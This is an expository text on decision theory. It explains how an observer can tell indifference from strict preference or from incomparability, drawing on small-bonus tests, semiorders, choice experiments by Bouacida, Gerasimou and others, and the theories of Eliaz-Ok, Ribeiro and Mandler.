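A real bonus gives the observer a bound on the difference in value between two options. If she switches from a to b for a bonus of 0.05 but refuses 0.01, then a is worth between 0.01 and 0.05 more to her than b. He can narrow this range by trying bonuses in between. The true difference in this example is 0.03, so she would refuse 0.025 and switch for 0.0375, which narrows the range to between those two figures. If a and b were exactly tied, smaller bonuses would keep lowering the upper bound but never bring it to zero, so he could report only that they were tied to within the smallest bonus he had tried.

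Experiments with payments have the same limit. Qiu and Ong (2017), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, asked subjects how much they would pay to let a lottery they had designed decide whether they accepted an offer. The fees rose from nothing to €2 in steps of 20 cents. A subject willing to pay at most 10 cents would refuse the 20-cent fee, just as someone with no interest in the lottery would.

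According to Danan, experimenters seldom use Savage's method to detect indifference, and usually let subjects randomise or delegate the choice instead. One defence of this practice is that an infinitely small bonus doesn't exist. Danan replies that a small bonus could still improve on the usual methods. He suggests using one to check reported violations of a standard axiom. For example, if a subject chooses in a cycle, the experimenter can add a cent to each rejected option. If the cycle persists, indifference can't explain it.

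A bound on how strongly someone prefers one option to another is often enough. In the planner's problem, Sam likes arrangements a and b equally but picks b, so a move to a, which would benefit Ruth, seems to make him worse off. Suppose the planner finds that Sam will take a if it comes with a cent. The planner still doesn't know whether Sam is exactly indifferent, but he can make the move and give Sam the cent. Sam is then no worse off, and Ruth is better off as long as the move is worth more than a cent to her.

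### Bonuses too small to notice

A bonus that is too large makes strict preferences look like ties, and one that the agent can't detect causes the opposite error. If the café improves its coffee so slightly that the tea drinker can't taste the difference, she goes on ordering tea out of habit, and the observer wrongly concludes that she strictly prefers it.

Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the usual economic theory of choice assumes people have almost perfect powers of discrimination. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, had already built a theory without this assumption. In it, indifference need not be transitive, and each level of utility has a "just noticeable difference", the smallest change that the person can detect from that level. The row of coffee cups is Luce's example, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in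 *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. The original has 401 cups running from one cube of sugar to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last.

Luce called the resulting preferences semiorders. Suzuki gives a theorem by Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes that describes them in the simplest case. For a finite set of options, a relation is a semiorder exactly when there are numbers u and a fixed threshold δ above zero such that

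a ≻ b if and only if u(a) > u(b) + δ.

The preferences the observer measured with the 0.05 bonus also have this form, with the bonus as the threshold. A drinker who can't taste small differences and an observer whose bonuses are too big will therefore produce the same pattern of intransitive ties. If the ties disappear when the observer uses smaller bonuses, his method caused them.

Both of the observer's bounds get looser when the agent has a threshold of her own, δ. She reliably takes the better option only when it is better by more than δ, and otherwise may take either.

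- If she refuses a bonus of ε, then a is worth at least ε − δ more to her than b.
- If she switches for a bonus of ε, then a is worth at most ε + δ more.

The observer can therefore conclude from a refusal that a is better only if the bonus is larger than her threshold δ. If δ is 0.02, he learns nothing about strict preference when she refuses a 0.01 bonus, because she might have refused it even if the options were tied. If she refuses a 0.05 bonus, he can infer a difference of at least 0.03.

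The observer can estimate her threshold by having her choose between b and b + ε and finding the smallest bonus ε that she reliably takes. He should use options like the ones he means to test. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* describes Weber's law of 1834, under which the just noticeable difference is proportional to the size of the original stimulus. By that rule, somebody who notices an extra gram in a spoonful of sugar won't notice it in a sack. Even a careful estimate may be too low, since it's easier to notice an improvement when comparing two otherwise identical coffees than when comparing a coffee with a tea.

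Money has an advantage as a bonus because anyone can see that $1.01 is more than $1.00. But the agent may not bother to think about a cent. Savage noticed that someone might decide differently for a dollar than for a penny because a penny wasn't worth careful thought. He dealt with this by assuming that thinking takes no effort, which he admitted was far from true in complicated decisions. An observer has to use a bonus large enough to be worth thinking about, and accept the wider bound that comes with it.

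### Satiation, strict priorities and unwelcome bonuses

If the agent doesn't want more of the bonus good, adding it to the unchosen option won't change her choice, and every choice will look like a strict preference. For example, somebody who has eaten enough pears won't switch to get another one. Step 1 of the procedure should catch this, and the observer can then try a different good. No good will work for a person who doesn't care at all what happens to him. Savage calls such a person imaginable but uninteresting and excludes him by a postulate.

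Continuity can fail too. Suppose a woman compares jobs by salary first, and prefers the one with a window only if the salaries are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. When two jobs pay the same, she takes the one with a window, but she would switch to the other for any raise, even one cent a year, so the observer wrongly records a tie.

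If the jobs differ only in salary and windows, he cannot discover his mistake from any choice, because a colleague who doesn't care about windows but takes one out of habit would choose the same way. The fruit buyer might likewise have a real but secondary taste for apples. Her choices cannot rule that out, but Danan's continuity assumption does.

A different bonus, such as a few extra minutes of holiday, could help. If the woman cares about windows more than about holidays, she won't give up the window for those minutes, though her colleague would. When two bonus goods give different results, the observer should believe the one that shows a strict preference, since that inference doesn't depend on continuity. If he has only money to offer, he will mistake her preference for indifference, but this will usually do little harm, because she wouldn't pay a cent to satisfy that preference.

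Some bonuses change the meaning of the option they are added to. Suppose a man likes two friends' dinner invitations equally and accepts Anna's, and Beth then offers him a dollar to come to hers instead. He may well refuse, because a dinner he is paid to attend is no longer a friendly invitation. The observer can detect this by asking whether he would rather go to Beth's with the dollar or without it. A better pudding would be a more suitable bonus, since it improves the evening without affecting the friendship.

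### Options the agent cannot compare

All of Danan's theorems assume that the agent can rank every pair of options. Suppose instead that she cannot rank two jobs, teaching and law, and picks teaching because she has to pick something. If the observer adds $100 a year to the lawyer's salary, she may still be unable to rank the jobs, and weak consistency then allows her to keep picking teaching. She may also be unable to rank them if the $100 is added to the teacher's salary instead, so she might then pick law.

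If the observer runs only step 3, he will conclude that she strictly prefers teaching. If he also runs step 5 and she turns down the improved job both times, he will at least see that something is wrong. Not responding to an improvement in either option is a recognised sign of incomparability.

Savage considered allowing for acts that a person can't compare. He thought this would capture indecision that people may not want to call indifference, but he guessed that it would prove "a blind alley" and that the theory would lose more in power than it gained in realism. Later experiments give some reason to doubt that guess. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the subjects made choices that fitted a model of incomplete preferences, and neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference could explain the pattern. When subjects like these refuse a bonus, they may strictly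 prefer the option without it, or they may not rank the two options at all.

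## Letting the agent choose several options, randomise or choose again

Testing for ties with small bonuses takes many questions. It might be quicker to ask the agent to name every option she would be happy with.

*Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida, 2021) gives an example of how letting people choose several options could help. An island has one pizza maker, who wants to save money by selling only one kind of pizza. Half the islanders like vegetarian and four-cheese equally and ham less. The other half like ham and four-cheese equally and vegetarian less. Four-cheese is at the top of everyone's ranking, but if all the islanders happen to order their other favourite, the pizza maker drops it. If he had asked them to name every pizza they would be happy with, they would all have named four-cheese.

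Economists call a record of all the options an agent would be willing to choose from each menu a choice correspondence. An observer can try to recover it in three ways.

| Method | Instruction | Incentive | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple selection | Choose every option you would be happy with | She gets one of the options she chose, sometimes with a small payment for choosing more | She names all her favourites and nothing she likes less |
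| Repetition | Choose one option, then choose again later from the same menu | One of her choices, drawn at random, becomes real | She changes her answer if she is indifferent, and only then |
| Randomisation | Choose one option, or set the odds of getting each | She gets the result of the draw | She mixes options if she is indifferent, and only then |

All three assumptions are stronger than weak consistency.

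### Paying for every option chosen

An agent who likes tea and coffee equally loses nothing by selecting only tea. Bouacida therefore pays her to select more. In his pay-for-certainty method, the agent selects as many options as she wishes, and a random draw decides which of them she gets. She also receives a bonus proportional to the share of the menu she selected. If the menu has two drinks and the full bonus is one cent, she earns one cent for selecting both and half a cent for selecting one.

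But the bonus also gives her a reason to select a drink she likes slightly less. Suppose tea is worth 200.4 cents to her and coffee 200 cents, and she values an even chance of either at the average, 200.2. If she selects only tea, she gets 200.4 + 0.5 = 200.9 cents. If she selects both, she gets 200.2 + 1 = 201.2, so she selects both although she prefers tea. In general, adding the worse of two drinks lowers the expected value of her drink by half the difference between them and raises her expected bonus by half the full amount. She adds it whenever the difference is smaller than the full bonus, so with a one-cent bonus we can't distinguish a tie from a preference worth less than a cent. A one-cent bonus on the unchosen drink has the same limit.

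Bouacida's solution is to ask about each menu twice, once with the payment and once without.

- With the payment, she names all her favourites, and perhaps some options she likes almost as much. Her answer may include too many options but not too few.
- Without the payment, she names nothing that she likes less than another option on the menu, because the draw might give it to her. But she may leave out some of her favourites, so her answer may include too few options but not too many.

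If the two answers match, the observer knows exactly which options are her favourites. If she names tea without the payment and both drinks with it, he knows that tea is a favourite and that coffee is either tied with it or very close. But if she names coffee without the payment and leaves it out when she would be paid to include it, at least one of the assumptions is false and he can't bound her favourites on that menu.

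Bouacida tried this on 214 subjects, who chose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and a memory task. He picked tasks because earlier work had found strong preferences between them, so ties might be uncommon. The four tasks make 11 menus of two or more tasks. He fully recovered the choice correspondence of 18 per cent of subjects and bounded that of another 40 per cent. Most of the remaining subjects contradicted themselves on only one or two menus, possibly by mistake.

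Subjects selected more than one task in 54 per cent of the choices that Bouacida observed. The payment may have caused some of those selections. Without it, only 15 per cent of subjects always selected a single task, which is better evidence that ties were common. Some ties probably reflected ignorance of the tasks, since subjects had stricter preferences when they had more information. But ties remained common even among subjects who had practised the tasks before choosing.

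Bouacida also checked whether the answers satisfied the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Among the subjects whose choice correspondence he fully recovered, 97 per cent satisfied it. Among those whose choice correspondence he could only bound, 92 per cent had at least one within the bounds that satisfied it. When he looked only at the answers given with the one-cent payment, 40 per cent of subjects satisfied the axiom, compared with 57 per cent of the subjects who had to name a single task.

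The lower share under multiple selection is weak evidence that selecting several options makes people less consistent, because the axiom is also much harder to satisfy in that case. There are 20,736 ways to pick one task from each of the 11 menus, and 24 of them satisfy the axiom, one for each strict ranking of four tasks. If subjects may select one or more tasks from each menu, there are about 26 million ways to answer, and only 75 satisfy the axiom, one for each ranking with ties allowed. Someone answering at random would therefore be about 400 times less likely to satisfy it than if they had to pick a single task from each menu.

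### Selecting several options without a payment for each

Georgios Gerasimou, in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, let people select several options but didn't pay them for each one. His 282 participants chose from 50 menus built from six pairs of £10 gift cards. In the forced-choice treatment, they had to select at least one pair from each menu. In the free-choice treatment, they could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

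Everyone started with some cash. At the end, one menu was drawn at random for each person, who was reminded of her earlier answer to it. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), an earlier draft, sets out what happened next:

- If she had selected some of the options but not all, she now chose one to keep. She also kept all her cash if it was one she had selected earlier, and only part of it otherwise.
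- If she had selected every option, she kept all her cash, but a random draw decided which option she got.
- If she had put off choosing, she chose now and kept only part of her cash.

Under these rules, selecting everything is risky unless she likes everything equally. Her incentive to answer truthfully is weaker when she selects only part of a menu. If she likes two of three options equally and the third less, she loses nothing by selecting only one of her favourites, because she can take it at the end and keep her cash. If she has a single favourite, she loses nothing by also selecting a second option, because she can still take the favourite. Gerasimou can therefore treat the options selected in such cases as favourites only if people answer truthfully when they gain nothing by it. Bouacida's payment would induce someone with two favourites to name both, but it would also produce some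 false ties.

Gerasimou compared each person's 50 answers with three models. In the utility maximisation model, a person has a complete ranking and selects everything at the top of it. The other two models allow for options that she can't compare. In one, she selects every option that nothing else on the menu beats. In the other, she selects an option only if she likes it at least as much as everything else on the menu, and puts off the choice if no option qualifies. Gerasimou counted a person's answers as well explained if they came within 10 per cent of a perfect fit to one of the models.

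The figures changed slightly between drafts. In the 2026 version of *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, the three models together explain about 55 per cent of people well. Utility maximisation is the best model for 33 per cent, and one of the two models with incomplete preferences is best for 22 per cent.

In the 2024 draft, which reports on 273 people, nearly 80 per cent of the people whom the models explained well had at least one tie in their recovered preferences. For 86 per cent of them, a single preference relation fitted best. Gerasimou's result depends on reading an unselected option as strictly worse than a selected one, or at least as not tied with it, which weak consistency alone doesn't allow.

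People in the free-choice treatment were significantly more consistent than those in the forced-choice treatment. People who answered faster also tended to be more consistent. Gerasimou suggests that people with clear preferences choose both quickly and consistently.

### Asking the same question again

Letting the agent choose again requires no new instruction, because she still picks one option at a time. If she picks tea from a menu of tea and coffee on Monday and coffee from the same menu on Tuesday, the observer can infer that she is indifferent between them, just as he can from a cycle, provided that her preferences stayed the same and she made no mistake.

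In 1959, Davidson and Marschak considered treating every such change of answer as a sign of indifference, but warned that this would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Another possible explanation is that people are still working out what they like. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) tests both explanations.

They recruited 308 subjects in the UK and Germany and built 15 menus from seven lotteries with money prizes. Nine menus had two lotteries, four had three and two had four. Each subject saw every menu five times, making 75 decisions in total, and received no feedback in between. Subjects could avoid choosing at a small expected cost, so those who found a menu too difficult didn't have to pick arbitrarily.

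If subjects were learning, their later choices should fit a strict ranking better than their earlier ones, and they did. In the last round, 57.5 per cent of subjects made choices that fitted some strict ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first. Subjects also decided faster. Those who went from inconsistent to consistent choices scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent.

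If a subject had stable ties, a single ranking with ties allowed should fit all 75 of their decisions, including the answers that changed. Such a ranking existed for about a quarter of subjects, and about half of these subjects had at least one tie. So stable indifference can fully explain the changing answers of roughly one subject in eight.

Davidson and Marschak's warning thus looks too pessimistic for this experiment, but only because Dohmen and Gerasimou assume more than weak consistency. To rule out universal indifference, an observer has to assume that a subject likes a lottery less if she never chose it in five rounds. Under that assumption, the observer will mistake indifference for preference in anyone who always breaks ties the same way.

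The same problem affects the evidence for learning. A subject may settle on a strict ranking because she has discovered what she prefers or because she has got into the habit of taking the lottery she took last time, and her choices in the last round would look the same either way. Dohmen and Gerasimou later retitled the paper *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*. "Convergence" is a safer word than "learning" because it doesn't imply that subjects discovered their preferences.

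### Why frequencies don't settle the matter

Suppose an observer offers the tea drinker the same two drinks ten times and counts how often she chooses each. If she chose by tossing a fair coin each time, the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one he saw, in either direction, would be as follows.

| Split | Chance under a fair coin |
|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 0.002 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.02 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.11 |
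| 7 to 3 | 0.34 |

Suppose an agent chooses between tea and coffee ten times. By the usual statistical standards, an observer can reject the hypothesis that she is choosing by tossing a fair coin if she takes tea all ten times, but not if she takes it eight times. The observer cannot infer from either result whether she is indifferent. An agent who likes both drinks equally may take tea every time because it comes first on the menu, and one who strictly prefers tea may take it only eight times because she twice said "coffee" by mistake.

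If she never made mistakes, one choice of coffee among many of tea would prove a tie, and frequencies wouldn't matter. But suppose she strictly prefers tea and takes coffee by mistake one time in ten. She then has about a 65 per cent chance of taking coffee at least once in ten choices, and over a 99 per cent chance in fifty. An observer who counts every change of answer as a tie is therefore more likely to mistake her preference for a tie the more data he collects.

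Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva, whose approach Bouacida describes, use a cut-off instead. They count an option among the agent's favourites only if she chooses it often enough, and treat rarer choices as errors. Suppose the cut-off is a quarter of all choices and an observer sees ten choices. If the agent tosses a fair coin, he will miss the tie about 11 per cent of the time. If she strictly prefers tea but makes a mistake one time in ten, he will wrongly find a tie about 7 per cent of the time. With twenty choices, these rates fall to about 4 and 1 per cent respectively.

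So more repetitions help if indifferent agents toss fair coins and mistakes are fairly rare, but not if indifferent agents choose out of habit.

Economists often model changing answers differently, using random utility models, which assume that an agent's liking for each option fluctuates at random and that she takes whichever she likes more at the moment. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) points out that such models commonly imply that exact ties have probability zero. An observer who uses a model with this implication rules out indifference before seeing any data, and will interpret a five-to-five split as five moments of preferring tea and five of preferring coffee.

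### Why people randomise when they aren't indifferent

Some changes of answer are clearly deliberate. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reviews a 2017 experiment in which Agranov and Ortoleva asked people the same question several times. When the repeats came in a row, 71 per cent of participants chose different lotteries, and 90 per cent did so when other questions came in between. Forgetfulness can't explain the changes in the first case, because the participants knew the questions were the same.

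Experimenters can also let people set the odds directly, for instance a 70 per cent chance of one lottery and a 30 per cent chance of the other. But people also mix options for reasons other than indifference. Rehbeck and Stelnicki offered people a choice between a larger and a smaller sum of money. According to Adeney, more than 70 per cent of the mixtures that people created gave them some chance of getting the smaller sum, and almost nobody can be indifferent between more money and less.

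A person may choose to randomise as a hedge. Suppose a woman can bet on which of two shapes is larger and has little idea which it is. She doesn't know her chance of winning either bet, but if she tosses a fair coin to decide which one to take, she has an even chance whichever shape is larger. A person who dislikes unknown odds may strictly prefer the coin toss to either bet. Economists call preferences of this kind convex. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, rules out a strict preference for mixing ordinary lotteries, because it places the value of a mixture between the values of the two lotteries.

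She may also toss a coin because she can't compare the options. Noise can produce something that looks like a mixture too, because her preference may vary from moment to moment and she may set the odds to match how often she would choose each option.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment to separate incomparability from hedging. They used bets on shapes because everyone wants to win the prize, so any difficulty in ranking the bets must come from uncertainty about the shapes. For each pair of shapes, subjects answered three questions:

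1. What chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be as good as the bet on the left shape? The subject could give a single number or a range.
2. What chance would be as good as the bet on the right shape?
3. Which bet do you want? The subject could also set the odds of getting each.

To make the first two answers count, the experimenters drew a lottery with a random chance of winning. A subject got the lottery if that chance was above her range and the bet if it was below. If it fell inside her range, she had an even chance of getting either.

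A subject who thinks in ordinary probabilities should give one number for each of the two bets, adding up to 100 per cent (such as 60 and 40), and take the better bet. She should mix the bets only if both numbers are 50. Halevy and colleagues contrast her with a subject who gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets and then mixes them evenly. They show that even very general models of complete and convex preferences don't allow the second subject's answers.

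A lottery with a 54 per cent chance of winning falls inside the range she gave for the left bet, so she accepted an even chance of the left bet or the lottery when she could have had the lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she must like this mixture at least as much as the lottery. The same goes for the mixture of the right bet and the lottery. If she also likes hedging, she should like an even chance of the two mixtures at least as much as the lottery. But this combination gives her one bet or the other half the time, with an even chance of winning, and the lottery the other half. Her overall chance of winning is 52 per cent, halfway between 50 and 54, so she would have to like a 52 per cent chance of the prize at least as much as a 54 per cent chance.

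The contradiction disappears if she couldn't compare the bets with the lottery, because then her range doesn't show that she liked the package at least as much.

Many of the choices that Halevy and colleagues observed fitted ordinary probabilities. The others almost never fitted the common models of aversion to unknown odds, and often didn't fit even very general models of hedging. Many subjects gave answers that didn't fit the hedging models in some decisions but not all. Subjects also tended to take longer when they gave a range, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. Halevy and colleagues conclude that people randomise deliberately because they are indifferent, because they want to hedge, and because they can't rank the options.

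Adeney found much less evidence of hedging or uncertainty about preferences, and much more evidence of noise. His experiment had 900 online participants in three treatments. In the first part, each participant mixed two lotteries. In the second, they mixed one of the original lotteries with the mixture they had just made. They could also skip a question and accept an unknown substitute lottery.

Suppose a participant's first mixture is 70 per cent lottery A and 30 per cent lottery B, and she is then offered A and that mixture. Adeney's explanations predict different answers:

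- If she made the mixture because she strictly prefers it to both lotteries, she should now take it outright. Adeney also accepts answers that put 90 per cent on it.
- If the mixture reflects a noisy preference for A, she should now put more than half the weight on A, because the mixture contains some of the lottery she likes less.
- If she doesn't know which lottery she prefers, she should probably have skipped both questions.

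Participants skipped only 10 to 15 per cent of the questions in the first part. About half of the remaining answers put all the weight on one lottery. When participants did mix lotteries, 75 to 80 per cent of their follow-up answers fitted noisy preference. Fewer than 15 per cent fitted a strict preference for mixing, which was lower than Adeney would have expected from people who set the odds at random.

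The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Halevy and colleagues asked about bets with unknown odds, which give people more reason to hedge and to feel unsure, whereas Adeney's lotteries had known odds. Adeney also measured uncertainty by whether people skipped a question and took an unknown lottery instead. Someone who can't rank A and B might well prefer an even chance of the two to the unknown lottery, and Adeney would then miss her uncertainty.

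Adeney's three explanations don't include ordinary indifference, but his results are consistent with a good deal of it. A participant who likes A and B equally also likes any mixture of them equally, so she may give any answer in the second part. Suppose that such people's second answers matched the prediction of noisy preference half the time by luck, and that everyone else's always matched. Then 40 to 50 per cent of the mixtures could have come from indifferent people, and the match rate would still be 75 to 80 per cent.

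An observer could narrow down why an agent mixes two options by adding a small bonus to one of them. Suppose a woman mixes tea and coffee evenly, and the observer adds a cent to the coffee. If she was indifferent, she now strictly prefers the coffee and should stop mixing and take it. If she was hedging or her preference is noisy, a small enough bonus should change her odds of choosing each drink only slightly. If she can't compare the two drinks, the cent may make no difference.

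## Telling indifference from inability to compare

A woman who is looking for a flat cares about quiet and light, and scores every flat she sees for both. She prefers one flat to another only if it is no worse in either respect and better in at least one. So far she has seen two:

- x = (3, 1), which is quiet and dark
- y = (1, 3), which is noisy and bright

A woman choosing between a quiet flat and a bright one may have no way of weighing quiet against light, and so no view on how the two flats compare. She would accept either, so an observer who asks her to name every flat she would be happy with will hear both and record a tie, even though she hasn't judged them equally good.

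The observer cannot discover his mistake from her choices between x and y alone, because an indifferent woman could also name both, take x every time or toss a coin. He needs a third option, and the most useful one is a slightly better version of x or y. Suppose the landlord of the quiet flat puts in a larger window, which makes it x+ = (3, 2).

| Menu | Flats she would accept | Reason |
|---|---|---|
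| x, y | x and y | Each is better in one respect |
| x, x+ | x+ | It is as quiet as x and lighter |
| x+, y | x+ and y | Each is still better in one respect |
| x, x+, y | x+ and y | x+ beats x, and nothing beats y |

If she liked x and y equally, then, since she prefers x+ to x, she would also prefer x+ to y and would turn y down whenever x+ was available. She doesn't, so she doesn't like x and y equally. She also doesn't strictly prefer one to the other, since she accepts either when they are the only flats on offer, so she can't compare them.

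Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness? Choice-theoretic foundations of incomplete preferences*, built a theory of choice on this kind of evidence. They were arguing against a common belief in economics that the preferences people reveal by choosing must be complete. In their theory, an agent is indifferent between x and y only if she ranks every other option in the same way against both. For every option z,

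x ≻ z if and only if y ≻ z, and z ≻ x if and only if z ≻ y.

The larger window breaks the second condition, because x+ ≻ x but not x+ ≻ y.

In the small-bonus test, refusing the improved option shows a strict preference only if the agent can compare every pair of options, as Danan assumes. Eliaz and Ok drop that assumption, but their observer knows that the agent would have accepted either flat before the improvement. This rules out a strict preference, so her refusal shows that she cannot compare the two flats.

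### A weaker axiom

The flat hunter's choices violate the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority, which her choices satisfy. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, state both axioms in parallel form, for any menu S and any option x on it.

- Revealed Preference: she accepts x from S if, for *at least one* option y that she accepts from S, there is some menu containing y from which she accepts x.
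- Revealed Non-Inferiority: she accepts x from S if, for *every* option y that she accepts from S, there is some menu containing y from which she accepts x.

Let S be the menu of all three flats. She accepts y from S, and she accepts x from the menu of x and y. By the first axiom she should therefore accept x from S, but she doesn't.

The second axiom has a stricter condition for requiring her to accept x. Since she accepts both x+ and y from S, it would require her to accept x from S only if she also accepted x from some menu containing x+, and she never does. The only other menu from which she rejects a flat is the one containing just x and x+, where the axiom doesn't require her to accept x for the same reason. She therefore satisfies the axiom on every menu.

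The two axioms rest on different readings of what it means for the agent to accept x when y is available. On the first, x is at least as good as y, so x must be good enough whenever y is. On the second, x is merely not worse than y, so to be good enough it must also not be worse than anything else she accepts.

Choices can still violate the weaker axiom. The café customer who switched from tea to coffee when water was added to the menu violates both axioms if the drink she picked each time was the only one she would accept.

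To apply these axioms, an observer has to know everything she would accept from each menu. If he sees only a single pick from each menu, he can't tell a flat she rejects from one she just didn't pick. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) proposes tests for incomplete preferences that allow for this limit, and uses them to compare complete and incomplete preferences in three earlier experiments.

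Single picks are sometimes enough if the observer already knows that x+ is strictly better than x. Suppose the flat hunter picks x over y, and later y over x+. These picks complete the same kind of cycle as the mug owner's choices with $4 and $6, so she can't compare y with either version of the quiet flat. But she may not make both picks even if she can't compare the flats. She will make them one time in four if she tosses a fair coin for each pair she can't rank, and never if she always takes the brighter flat out of habit.

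### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers use the same three-option pattern to argue that some values can't be ranked. Joseph Raz treats two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third option could be better than one but not the other. In Ruth Chang's example, a person may find that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better than the other. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea but not better than the coffee, so the original tea and the coffee can't have been equally good.

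Raz and Chang are mainly concerned with which options are actually better, whereas the observer wants to know what the agent likes. Their reasoning also applies to preferences, but what it shows is disputed in both cases. Chang thinks the drinks are comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". An agent who regards two flats as on a par and one who can't compare them at all may accept the same flats from every menu, so an observer can't settle that dispute by offering more flats.

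A different objection is that the person may have a ranking but not be able to tell what it is. Suppose coffee is in fact worth slightly more to her than the original tea, or slightly less, and she can't detect such small differences. Then she may notice that the fragrant tea is better than the plain one and fail to notice that it is better than the coffee. A fixed threshold of discrimination is enough to produce the pattern. Say that she notices only differences of more than 1, and that the options are worth:

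- x = 10
- y = 10.8
- x+ = 11.5

She notices that x+ is better than x, since their values are 1.5 apart. She notices no difference between y and x, which are 0.8 apart, or between x+ and y, which are 0.7 apart. She will therefore accept the same options from every menu as the flat hunter, although she has an exact value for each option.

We can tell the two women apart with a larger improvement. If x and y differ by no more than the threshold, raising x's value by more than twice the threshold must make it noticeably better than y. In this example, x is certain to win if it is worth more than 12. But no amount of extra quiet will make the flat hunter give up the bright flat. Even (100, 1) doesn't beat (1, 3). Real people are rarely so extreme, but the size of the improvement they need is informative. If someone readily notices a $100 rise in salary when the job stays the same, but still can't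 choose between teaching and law after a $10,000 rise in one salary, failure to notice small differences is a poor explanation for the indecision.

### What the theory does and doesn't identify

The observer now calls two options incomparable if he finds a third option that the agent ranks strictly against one of them but not the other. If he finds no such option, he calls the pair a tie. Economists call a transitive preference relation regular if every incomparable pair has such a third option.

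That default can mislead the observer. Suppose the landlord never enlarges the window, and the only other flats on the market are (0, 0) and (4, 4). The flat hunter prefers both x and y to (0, 0), and prefers (4, 4) to both. Since she ranks each of these flats the same way against x as against y, the observer records a tie. She still can't compare x and y, but her choices among the flats on this market don't show it.

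Ribeiro and Riella (2016), in *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference*, clarify how much of the distinction between indifference and inability to compare comes from the agent's choices and how much from the observer's convention. If the observer only wants a relation that accounts for what she accepts, regularity adds no restriction. She accepts the options that nothing on the menu beats, which depends only on her strict preferences. He can treat the remaining pairs as indifferent or incomparable and explain her choices equally well, as long as the resulting relation is transitive.

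Ties have a meaning in the agent's behaviour only if her preference is regular. Ribeiro's 2016 thesis, *Preordens regulares e indiferença comportamental*, defines two options x and y as behaviourally indifferent when she treats them as interchangeable. This means that, for any menu, she accepts x when it is added exactly when she would accept y if it were added instead, and the other options she accepts are the same in both cases.

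Ribeiro proves that if a transitive relation, with or without gaps, accounts for her choices in this way, then exactly one regular relation does too. He builds it by keeping all her strict preferences and turning every gap without a witness into a tie. Its ties are exactly the pairs she treats as interchangeable, and in general it is the only relation for which this is true.

If x and y have a witness and her preferences are transitive, the observer can conclude that she doesn't like x and y equally. If they have no witness, he knows only that he could swap one for the other in any menu he has considered without affecting her choices. She may like them equally, or he may need to look at more flats. For many purposes he only needs to know that they are interchangeable, but a new option may overturn a tie recorded this way, while a gap with a witness will remain a gap.

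Ribeiro also argues that the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority is too strong as a general test for incomplete preferences. This objection applies only to infinite menus. Suppose a woman can't compare a holiday with any sum of money, and is offered the holiday or any whole number of dollars. For every sum there is a larger one, so the holiday is the only option that nothing beats. She would have accepted $1 if the only alternative had been the holiday, so by the axiom she should accept $1 here too, which would be absurd. With finite menus, something she accepts always beats each option she rejects, so the problem can't arise.

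### One choice or a sequence of trades

Mandler (2009) finds that one-shot choices can't separate indifference from incompleteness, which seems to contradict Eliaz and Ok. He uses sequences of trades instead. An agent who swaps options may end up with something worse than she started with if she can't rank them, but not if she is indifferent between them.

The flat hunter can end up worse off after two swaps, just as the mug owner could have lost $2. She swaps x+ for y, which she doesn't think is worse, and then swaps y for x. She is left with the same quiet flat, but without the larger window.

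Mandler (2025) turns this into a test in a later chapter of *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*. An agent is indifferent between two options if swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one. Swapping x+ for y is harmless by itself, but then swapping y for x makes the sequence harmful, so the agent isn't indifferent between x and y.

Mandler shows that his test is equivalent to the simpler criterion used by Eliaz and Ok, which requires the two options to have the same set of options above them and the same set below. Mandler and Eliaz and Ok therefore distinguish indifference from inability to compare in the same way, but they give the observer different evidence.

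| | What the observer sees | How a gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| One choice from x and y | A pick, or both names | It doesn't |
| Eliaz and Ok | Everything she would accept from each of many menus | An improved x still doesn't displace y |
| Mandler | What she holds and swaps over time | A run of acceptable swaps can end in a loss |

In any single choice, the agent can reasonably take an option that nothing on the menu beats. This holds whether she is indifferent among such options or unable to rank them, so Mandler finds no observable difference between the two in a single choice. Eliaz and Ok don't dispute this, but their observer infers her strict preferences from many menus and uses them to identify which of the remaining pairs she is indifferent between. Each choice can still be one-shot, provided that the observer sees enough of them and can combine the results.

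Trades are harder to use as evidence, because Mandler's result concerns which sequences of trades are rational. A sensible agent with gaps will avoid the losing sequence, perhaps by refusing to give up what she has, as the mug owner did. But people also refuse swaps out of inertia or distrust of the person offering. An observer who sees the flat hunter keep x+ when offered y can learn more by starting her with y and offering x+. If she keeps y too, she has no strict preference that she is willing to act on, though he still can't rule out laziness.

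### When choices vary at random

An observer often can't ask for everything that the agent would accept, but can watch her choose repeatedly from the same menus. Ok and Tserenjigmid extend Eliaz and Ok's method to such records. They treat an option as acceptable if she chooses it with a probability above zero, and then apply the same rules:

- She strictly prefers x to y if she always chooses x from the two.
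- She is indifferent if she sometimes chooses each of them, and every third option that one of them always beats, or always loses to, stands in the same relation to the other.
- Otherwise she is indecisive.

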